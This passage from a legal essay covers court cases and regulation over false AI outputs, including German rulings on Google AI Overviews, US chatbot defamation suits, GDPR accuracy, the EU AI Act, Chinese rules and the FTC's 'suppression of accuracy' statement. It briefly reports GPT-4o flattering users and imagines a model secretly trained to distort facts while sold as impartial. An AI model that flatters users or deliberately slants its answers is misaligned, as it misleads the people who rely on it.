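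The doctor wrote to Google that day and explained the mistake. Google told him it would do nothing, even after his lawyer sent a formal demand on 15 September. Search Engine Journal reports that the court could confirm the mix-up from its own records. The court ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer, again with fines of up to €250,000. It thought Google could have found the error by comparing the answer with the sources, or even by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Because the case was urgent, the court decided without hearing Google first, and Google can still challenge the order.

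In terms of the correspondence theory, the answer arranged real parts wrongly. The professor, the conviction and the labour-court cases all existed, and only the connection to this man was false. Search Engine Journal suggests that such errors occur because a system retrieves pages that match a person's role, city or recent history and combines them into a single account. It compares the case with that of a German court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot described in 2024 as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

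Some of the usual tests would probably have missed the error. In a test for consistency, the answers would have looked consistent, because later searches with other terms produced similar texts. Checking each claim against its source would have helped only if the checker had asked whether the professor in the source was the same man.

### Berlin: a new kind of search result

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of the same product. A perfume company sued for trademark infringement because overviews and AI Mode answers listed cheaper imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers. European law allows such a claim only if the defendant itself uses the trademark, which means controlling the use and making it part of its own commercial communication.

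The court found that Google did neither. A reasonably attentive user would recognise the overview as a new format for search results, in which an AI summarises what others have published, and Google didn't need to add a disclaimer. The text depended on which third-party information matched the query, and nothing indicated that Google favoured its advertising customers. The court rejected the application. A claim under unfair-competition law also failed, because a search engine and a perfume company are not competitors.

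The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict partly because the cases involved different law and different facts. In Berlin, the perfume company did not ask the court to correct a false claim about a company's conduct, and according to SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, the texts largely stayed within what the ordinary search results contained. The perfume company also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act on a complaint, so the judgment leaves open whether Google could be liable for such a failure.

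But the two courts also disagree about things that don't depend on trademark law. LG Berlin II thought that users see an overview as a summary of other people's content, even if it doesn't expressly refer to its sources, while LG München I thought that users take it as a complete answer and have no reason to check it. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google can influence its algorithms, but the Berlin judges found that Google doesn't steer the content of the answers. Both are partly right, because Google chooses the training, the instructions and the sources its system may search, but nobody at Google chooses the sentence that appears on the screen. Knowing more about the model's activations won't settle which kind of control matters, because that is a legal question.

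### Three American cases

*Walters v. OpenAI* was one of the first American defamation cases about a chatbot to reach a decision on the evidence. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, of embezzling money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

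In May 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, for several reasons that would each have been enough. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact in context, because OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and Riehl didn't believe the accusation. Walters had also failed to show negligence. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful provider would have done differently. The court refused to hold that releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable however careful it had been. The court also found no actual malice, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the output, and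 Walters admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

The facts of this case favoured the provider, because the false statement had only one reader, who was sceptical, and it caused no damage. The case doesn't show that a warning protects a company when thousands of people read an accusation and believe it.

*Starbuck v. Google* is at a much earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, claims that Google's former chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage a court generally asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him.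 Judge Meghan Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

One of those questions is whether a model can report on its own programming. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams was not willing to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the system "can review and understand its own programming". That was cautious, but the chatbot's statements are weak evidence. A model writes about its own training in the same way as it writes about anything else, and a user who asks whether it is biased against him has suggested an answer. Anthropic's experiments with Claude do show that a model can name a sport it is representing at that moment, but that concerns only its present activations. Actual malice would require evidence of what people at Google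 knew or intended, and for that, internal messages, test results and records of complaints would be far more useful.

The third case, *Keene v. Google*, concerns AI Overview. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that AI Overview described James Keene, a writer and television producer, as serving a life sentence for killing three women. Keene had served 17 months for a marijuana offence, and the television series *Black Bird* is based on his time in prison alongside a suspected serial killer. He says he warned Google several times and that the claims remained available for at least two months. He is seeking at least $250 million.

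Google argued that people should not treat an overview's contents as statements of fact. It also argued that Keene is a limited public figure, someone who counts as public only for certain matters, and so had to make a plausible case that Google acted with actual malice. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois granted two of Google's requests for dismissal, denied two others and allowed Keene to file an amended complaint. World Journal didn't report which requests succeeded, so its coverage doesn't show whether the court accepted or rejected either argument.

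The argument about statements of fact is hard to reconcile with how Google describes the product. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Google says it works to ensure that the great majority of overviews give accurate information, and a text that gives accurate information states facts. The Munich judges made the related point that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

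American courts have not settled whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, covers text that a model writes. If it does, many claims over false statements by AI systems would fail before a court considered fault.

### Where the state of mind returns

A newspaper editor can know that a sentence is false when she prints it, but usually nobody at an AI company has seen a chatbot's sentence when the chatbot produces it. A court that looks for actual malice at that moment will therefore rarely find any. Fault has to come from how the company's people designed the system, what they told users about it, or how they responded to complaints.

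For design, the usual question in negligence is whether a reasonable company would have taken a further precaution. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose checking an answer about a named person costs a tenth of a cent. One answer in a million would be seriously defamatory, the check catches half of these, and the average harm is $10,000. Then *P* × *L* is 0.0000005 × $10,000, or half a cent, and leaving out the check is negligent. If the check costs a whole cent, it isn't. The figures are invented, and courts in defamation cases seldom calculate in this way, but they do indicate what evidence Walters lacked.

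Research on calibration could supply some of that evidence. A claimant could ask why a provider left out a check like the one Kalai and colleagues tried, in which a model answers twice and withholds contradictory answers. The claimant would not have to prove anything about the model's beliefs. Any correct answers withheld by the check would count toward *B*. If probes could one day detect false statements reliably, a provider that ignored their results would look even more careless. Current probes are too unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of statements to set that standard.

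The Georgia court weighed OpenAI's warnings in its favour, but LG München I did not excuse Google on the ground that readers could check the links. The outcomes may differ because Riehl had several signs that the particular answer was unreliable, whereas LG München I noted that Google's overview itself contained no hint of unreliability. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers tell which answer to doubt, and neither does a model that states the same confidence in every answer. Few readers follow the links, either. Search Engine Journal cites a Pew Research finding that users clicked on a link inside the AI summary in only 1 per cent of the searches that produced a summary.

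A complaint changes a company's legal position most, because the company then knows about the falsehood. A regional court in Hamburg centred its reasoning on this in a case about invented customer criticism. It attributed the AI overview directly to Google but did not hold Google liable for every error, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). Google had to act once the company that complained had shown specifically that the claim was untrue. LG München I left open whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint, since Google had received one, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. In an American court, Keene's repeated warnings could similarly be evidence that Google knew the claim was false and let it continue.

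Stopping a falsehood is harder for a chatbot's operator than for a newspaper, which can take down an article. The chatbot writes a new text for each query, so the same accusation can return in other words. Google told the Munich court that the disputed overviews had disappeared, but the judges thought they might come back and granted the injunction. German courts can grant such an injunction without finding fault, but they fine a company for breaching it only if the company was at fault. A judge may therefore eventually have to ask what Google did to prevent a repetition.

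A provider could block every answer about the person concerned, but this would also suppress true statements. Techdirt warns that companies can't guarantee correct answers and might withdraw chatbots from countries that follow the Munich court. It also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable. This is a serious objection to awarding damages for every error, but a weaker one to requiring providers to correct a specific falsehood after a well-founded complaint, because they could still answer other questions.

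### Falsehoods that name nobody

Defamation law depends on the defamed person coming forward. The doctor in Aachen learned about the accusation only because a colleague ran the search. If it had appeared in private conversations with a chatbot, he might never have found out. Once he knew, he had a claim. But if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine or invents an election result, there may be nobody who can sue for defamation, because the answer may not name anyone whose reputation it could damage.

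In 2025, a group of doctors went to court in Frankfurt over a Google AI overview about penis enlargement surgery, which said that surgeons cut off a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The overview didn't name the doctors. They relied on antitrust law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, and claimed that they were losing visitors to their websites, according to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole and dismissed the application. The court thought an objectively incorrect overview could be unlawful in another case.

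Even if the doctors had won, the law would have protected their business and not the patients who read the overview. A patient harmed after following a false answer may be able to sue for negligence, but would have to show that the answer caused the harm. Someone who only ends up with a false belief about surgery or history has usually lost nothing a court can compensate. Data-protection complaints don't help in these cases, because they concern information about identifiable people.

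Basing fault on the provider's decisions therefore works only when a claimant challenges them. A company that answers complaints promptly could satisfy every court described here while its model kept giving millions of people the same wrong account of a medical procedure. A regulator could test for such errors without waiting for a victim, and some legal scholars propose a duty to prevent what they call careless speech. Both approaches would need a standard for judging answers that nobody has complained about.

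## Accuracy requirements in European and Chinese law

A court can order a company to withdraw a false statement after someone objects to it. Accuracy rules apply earlier, so a regulator can act before anyone's reputation suffers. The European Union has one for information about people and another for high-risk AI systems, and China has one for generative AI services open to the public.

### A rule written for records

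The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires this data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives the person concerned a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that gives the wrong capital of Australia doesn't break the accuracy rule, because the error concerns no particular person.

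"Accurate" in the GDPR is close to "true", because each item of data is compared with the facts. But accuracy also depends on the purpose of the data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that he can't use the right to rectification to correct his mistakes afterwards. If he wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the record of his answer is accurate, because its purpose is to show what he knew.

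A provider could try to extend this reasoning to chatbots by arguing that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text, and that a plausible falsehood serves that purpose. A task force of European regulators addressed a similar argument in its 2024 report on ChatGPT. It found that users are likely to take the output as factually accurate, and that warning them about errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle.

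The right to rectification suits a database, where the controller can find the wrong entry and overwrite it. Anyone can compare a language model's output with the facts, but it is unclear what in the model the controller should overwrite to correct a false one.

### Whether a model stores personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2024, argues that a language model contains no personal data to overwrite. The argument starts with how models split text into tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal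 data, but these all identify a particular person or describe something about them. The authority found that neither tokens nor the relationships a model learns between them do this.

Researchers have made some models reproduce training text that includes personal details. The Hamburg DPA says that such output may match the training data by coincidence, and that confirming a match requires expertise and access to that data. In its view, this is probably too much effort to count as a reasonable way of identifying someone, and extracting text this way may also be illegal. It concludes that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model itself. If a company's chatbot says something false about Mia Müller, she can demand that the company correct the output, but not that it change the model's weights. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical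 report.

By the argument from tokens, a paper file about Mia Müller would hold no information about her either, because no single letter in it describes her. But the arrangement of the letters carries that information. In a language model, the equivalent arrangement would be spread over many weights and would affect the activations when the model processes her name. A model that can identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother must hold that information in some form, even if none of its tokens does.

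The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators agree on common positions, took a different approach in December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of such data. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no. It accepted much of Hamburg's technical description, including that models usually contain no separate records about people, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it added that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters, and that someone may be able to extract it.

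Under the opinion, regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chances of extracting training data about individuals and of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the company must provide the evidence. A model designed to answer questions about particular people using personal data from its training can never be anonymous.

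| | Hamburg | European Data Protection Board |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as holding personal data | An item that refers to a particular person | Information that someone could obtain by reasonable means |
| Whether a language model does this | No | It depends on the model |
| What the accuracy principle covers | Inputs and outputs | By implication, also the model, unless it is anonymous |

The last entry is an inference, because the board was asked about anonymity and the legal grounds for using data, not about accuracy. But Article 5 applies to all personal data, so the accuracy principle should cover any that a model contains. Germany's federal authority also interpreted the opinion to mean that models may contain personal data, and in 2025 it opened a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

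This legal disagreement parallels the dispute about representation. Hamburg's authority looked for an explicit entry, like a database row, and everyone agrees that a neural network has none. The board asks what people can get out of a model, which is closer to what a probe tests. The difference could matter in practice. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe could sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model never gave, and some of their questions were about people's spouses. Asking the model would not produce such a name, but a researcher with the weights could train a probe to pick it out of a list. Under the board's test, whether the model holds personal data would then depend on how likely anyone is to do that.

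The legal question is also narrower than the philosophical one. The GDPR applies if a model holds somebody's date of birth, even if no pattern in the model marks the date as true. The Othello model could likewise keep a record of the board without marking it as true. Research on truth directions therefore can't settle the dispute between the regulators, but research on how models store particular facts could help.

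### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that could force regulators to decide. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) announced a complaint to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this wasn't technically possible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block all information about him.

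If the training text hardly ever gives Schrems's birthday, the date ChatGPT gave was probably a guess, as Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination would predict. Schrems may have been asking OpenAI to correct a record that never existed. In that case, the appropriate remedy would be for ChatGPT to reply that it doesn't have the date, and noyb complained that it hadn't done so.

The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder his third son, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of any crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A model guessing at random would seldom get all of these right, so ChatGPT had probably learned something about him.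 Still, with so many people asking about themselves, we would expect some striking coincidences.

In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. OpenAI told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had since gained online search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the falsehood may remain inside the model and that the GDPR covers internal data as much as data a company shares. If Hamburg's authority is right, OpenAI's current duty to correct ends once the outputs are accurate. Under the board's approach, a regulator would still have to examine the model.

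No regulator has decided either case. According to noyb's log of the complaint about Schrems, Austria's authority first attempted conciliation, and the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator in January 2025. The group's list of AI cases still showed it as pending in October 2026. The Irish regulator has also taken over the Norwegian complaint and was still handling it that month, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

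### What a correction would change

In an unrelated Dutch case, somebody asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data used to train its models. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) summarises the company's answers. OpenAI said that its training data does not link information to identities and has no index like a search engine's. It said it can look for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this won't find every passage about a person. It searched for the complainant's address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The complainant wrote that they were still dissatisfied, but the Commission closed the case after they didn't respond to its final enquiry.

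Filtering future training data, blocking a name and adding a search tool all leave a model already in use unchanged. The remaining option is to change the model itself. The Hamburg DPA doubts that anyone can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model's performance, and cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question. But Anthropic had amplified one feature inside the model far beyond its normal level, so the experiment is weak evidence that a small correction would do similar damage. Researchers have also altered individual facts in models.

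A better reason for doubt is that models seem to store "A is B" separately from "B is A". Suppose OpenAI trained a model to stop completing "Mia Müller was convicted of" with "fraud". The model might still answer "Mia Müller" when asked who committed that fraud. A regulator that orders a correction should therefore test it with many differently worded questions, including reversed ones, and with the search tool switched off.

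The same kind of test could show whether the model contains anything to correct. If a model without search tells the same murder story about a man every time it is asked, say ten times, it has probably learned some association that produces the story. If it gives him ten different careers, it is making them up each time, and fine-tuning it to deny one of them would achieve little. The EDPB's opinion may cover even invented careers, since it mentions obtaining personal data that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

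Jansen asks whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. According to the article, this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A user who asks for a vampire story about a real politician gets false sentences about him, but nobody would want a regulator to correct them. Holmen's output appeared factual, because he had asked who he was and got something that looked like a biography.

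Canada's privacy regulators reached findings on OpenAI sooner. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that they criticised OpenAI for giving users no way to correct their data and for its weak efforts to acknowledge inaccurate answers. Among other changes, the company agreed to explain better how people can challenge the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells them. This makes it easier to complain but doesn't settle what OpenAI must change in response to a complaint.

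### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "accuracy" in a different sense, to mean how often a system gets things right. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges to research facts and law.

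The Act does not set a minimum score or prescribe a way of measuring accuracy. The provider chooses the metric, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and must declare in the instructions for use both the metric and the level achieved. Article 15 directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance.

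The choice of metric can make a useless program look better than a useful one. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 950 applicants, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. A second program finds 40 of the suitable applicants but also lets through 100 unsuitable ones. It is right about 40 + 850 = 890 applicants, or 89 per cent. The first program has the higher accuracy but finds none of the suitable applicants, while the second finds 80 per cent of them. This difference is clear only if the provider also declares the share of suitable applicants found. The requirement that accuracy be "appropriate" should rule out the program that rejects everybody, but it does not settle closer cases.

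Written answers leave even more room for choice in the metric, as the three ways of scoring the invented account of Canberra showed. The provider of a research tool for judges could defend any of the three, and a court comparing two products would have to notice that their percentages measured different things. The duty to declare the metric is therefore at least as valuable as the duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, because it lets buyers and regulators see what a score leaves out.

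Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of regulated products a year later, but an amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### General-purpose models

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system just because people ask it important questions. If a research tool for judges and a student's chatbot run on the same model and give the same wrong answer about a statute, Article 15 applies only to the judges' tool. A company that adapts a general chatbot for one of the listed uses can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

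The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including evaluating and reducing "systemic risks", or large-scale harms to the public. The Act's preamble mentions the spread of false content as one possible systemic risk, and the voluntary code of practice for providers lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model properties that may contribute to such risks. These providers could therefore be expected to consider false output, but only as a source of large-scale harm.

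Another article requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system and to mark generated content as artificial. These disclosures identify the source of a sentence, which can still be false. A general chatbot that tells a million students that Sydney is the capital of Australia breaks neither the accuracy principle of the GDPR nor Article 15.

### China's draft and final measures

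China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed a much stricter rule in April 2023. Article 4 of its draft measures on generative AI required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to prevent false information. The rule applied to any topic, so naming the wrong capital for a country would have been a violation. If users reported prohibited content, the provider would have had to block it and, within three months, stop the model from producing it again by retraining or similar means.

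The final measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take effective steps, depending on the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The draft had also required providers to guarantee the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data, whereas the final text requires them to improve both. The final text drops the three-month deadline, but providers must still stop illegal content promptly, correct the problem, including through further training, and report it.

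Lawyers would call this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Under the draft rule, every wrong answer would have been a violation, however careful the provider was. Under the final rule, a regulator has to ask what the provider did to reduce errors, roughly as an American court would in a negligence case. In making this change, the drafters accepted that nobody can guarantee the truth of everything a language model writes. Kalai and colleagues later gave a mathematical reason to expect such errors from pretrained models. A model could avoid them by declining most questions, but it would then be of little use.

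Technical difficulty can't fully explain why the government relaxed the requirement for ordinary facts, though. Providers can't guarantee that a model will never produce forbidden political content either, yet the government kept an absolute ban on the content it cared about most. The final measures still prohibit content that incites subversion or damages the country's image, as well as false and harmful information that other laws ban.

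Later Chinese rules haven't restored the requirement that generated content be true. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated content, much as the EU's do. A 2024 technical standard, which a 2025 national standard builds on, is more specific about accuracy. Under it, providers should bring generated content closer to "scientific common sense and mainstream views" and reduce errors. They should also test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Serious inaccuracy is only one of the 31, listed as a risk of sensitive services such as medical or financial information. If the questions were spread evenly across the risks, a model could fail every question about inaccuracy and still pass.

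Mainstream opinion is much easier to check than truth, and a provider could meet this standard with a model that represents only what most people say. That makes no difference where most people are right, but in the simulated country whose articles mostly name the wrong mountain as the highest, a model that followed the survey data and named the right one would get a lower score. The risk is greater in a country whose government controls much of what gets published, because the government can influence which views count as mainstream.

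## The United States policy on "truthful outputs"

No federal law in the United States requires a chatbot to give accurate answers. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has tried to influence what language models write, first through federal purchasing and then through the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

### From "truth-seeking" to "truthful outputs"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids a model from slanting its answers towards ideological dogmas.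 It also forbids the developer from deliberately building partisan judgments into the model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can easily see them.

The definition of truth-seeking requires truthfulness and something like calibration, and few people would object to either. But the order doesn't give a standard for deciding which answers are true, and its two principles can conflict. Its list of objectionable ideas includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers have tested whether employers are less likely to call back applicants with equally good CVs when their names suggest that they are black. If a model reported the results truthfully, some officials might think it favoured one of the listed ideas.

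On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, with instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which summarise how a developer trained and tested a model. The memo sets no minimum score for truthfulness.

Three digital-rights groups oppose what followed the order, but they accept that the order itself may well be lawful as a purchasing rule, because a government can generally decide what speech it buys (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). They also point out that in the same order Trump told the government to be hesitant about regulating how models work in the private marketplace.

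On the day of the memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. It directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced its policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The Federal Register published it as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July, and the public could comment until the end of the month. At the end of August, the register still listed the statement as proposed.

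| Document | Date | Key phrase | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | 23 July 2025 | "truth-seeking" | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers |
| Memo M-26-04 | 11 December 2025 | "Unbiased AI Principles" | The same |
| Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025 | "truthful outputs" | The FTC and other agencies |
| FTC's proposed statement | 1 July 2026 | "suppression of accuracy" | Nobody directly |

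The July order treats truth as something a developer has to work towards, whereas the December order treats a model's outputs as already truthful until a state law makes the company change them. The December order doesn't define "truthful outputs" or explain how anyone would recognise them.

### The Commission's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the usual test. The FTC must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and that matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC applies this to AI companies roughly as follows:

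1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources.
2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on it.
3. A company that deliberately makes its outputs worse to serve some other aim, and doesn't tell consumers, therefore deceives them.
4. A state law that makes a company do this conflicts with the federal ban on deception, so the state law gives way.

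The FTC finds the promise in companies' marketing and in the nature of the product, since people buy a problem-solving tool to solve their problems. As evidence of reliance, it cites an AI developer's finding that more than 90 per cent of the time, consumers accept outputs without further checking, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) quotes the FTC's view that misleading a "significant minority" of consumers is enough for deception, and that half-truths count as misleading.

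The FTC uses "steering" to mean deliberately shaping a model's outputs towards an objective, which a company could do through training, written instructions or filters. The term is unrelated to the activation steering that researchers use. The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices". A company might also steer a model to avoid public anger over politically sensitive answers, promote its own politics or avoid liability under a state law, but the motive doesn't excuse the company.

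The FTC's theory exempts hallucinations because they result from the limits of the technology, not from a decision to put something else ahead of accuracy. If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia because its training text often did, that is an error. It would be a deception if the company had trained the chatbot to answer "Sydney" as a favour to that city's tourist board while still advertising the best possible answers. The user reads the same false sentence in both cases, but the theory depends on whether the company is honest about its aims, so the FTC doesn't have to know whether a model has beliefs or a truth direction.

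The FTC also exempts limits meant to prevent cyberattacks, and the blocking of content that the constitutional right to free speech clearly doesn't protect, such as child pornography.

A company may pursue other aims if it discloses them. The disclosure must dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the best possible answer. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later disappears into small print. The more the company's aim would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

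### Support for the Commission's view

The argument is most persuasive when a company hides an aim that its customers would care about. For example, a developer whose founder sympathises with one side in a war might train its chatbot to understate the number of civilians that side has killed, and advertise it as an impartial research tool. A user who asked for the figure couldn't see that anything was wrong, even by comparing answers with a friend, who would get the same number. A journalist might find that the figure was too low but couldn't tell whether it came from a bad source or an instruction. Only people inside the company would know, and a government agency can make them hand over their emails.

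Several opponents of the statement accept this much. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with twenty other attorneys general, agrees that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the companies may be accountable for those statements. The three digital-rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may cover a company that secretly builds a product to behave differently from how the company describes it.

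The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports the proposal and wants the FTC to go further. FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that foreign governments influence American models by filling the web with free, frequently cited articles from state media. It cites its own finding that these sources are overrepresented when American models answer questions about international conflicts. It asks the FTC to require a notice when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's state media, just as a reviewer must disclose that a manufacturer paid for the review.

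FDD's most useful proposal is that a developer that advertises accuracy should have records showing where its main data came from and how it decides what shapes the model's answers. The FTC would treat these records as support for the company's claims, so the proposal wouldn't create a new reporting duty.

But FDD's evidence is also a problem for the theory it supports. If propaganda gets into a model through ordinary training text, the model's answers are distorted without any steering by the developer. To make them more accurate, the developer would have to intervene, for example by giving state media less weight. That would be steering, and it would count against one side in an international dispute.

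### Whether there is an unaltered output

Opponents argue that there is no baseline version of a model for a company to depart from. The attorneys general list choices that shape outputs from the beginning, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes the point most fully. It argues that a model starts out reproducing the patterns of its training text and that any further factual reliability comes from developers' work, so developers are not suppressing accuracy that the model had by default.

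ZwillGen goes too far when it cites the reversal curse as evidence that a model cannot know facts. The curse shows only that models have trouble recalling some facts in one direction. The firm's main point doesn't depend on this claim, and readers can test that point by looking for an output that might count as unaltered.

| Candidate for the unaltered output | Why it is a poor standard of truth |
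|---|---|
| What the model writes after pretraining | It repeats common errors and may not answer the question at all |
| What it writes after post-training for helpfulness | It already depends on what developers and raters preferred |
| What it wrote before a particular change | The earlier version may have been less accurate |

OpenAI's GPT-4o is an example of the last row. In 2025, OpenAI reworked a version of the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ZwillGen asks whether a developer who trains a model to resist a user's bias has overridden the user's objective or prevented an inaccuracy. In the plain sense of "alter", OpenAI altered its model's outputs, and very probably made them more truthful.

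The firm also asked three chatbots who the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century were. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude chose Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, and Gemini chose the same three as Claude in a different order. None of these lists is wrong, and none can be the "best output", because the ranking has no agreed criteria. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, similarly notes that anyone can establish who the fortieth president was, but historians could give a dozen reasons why Ronald Reagan won and weight them in any number of ways.

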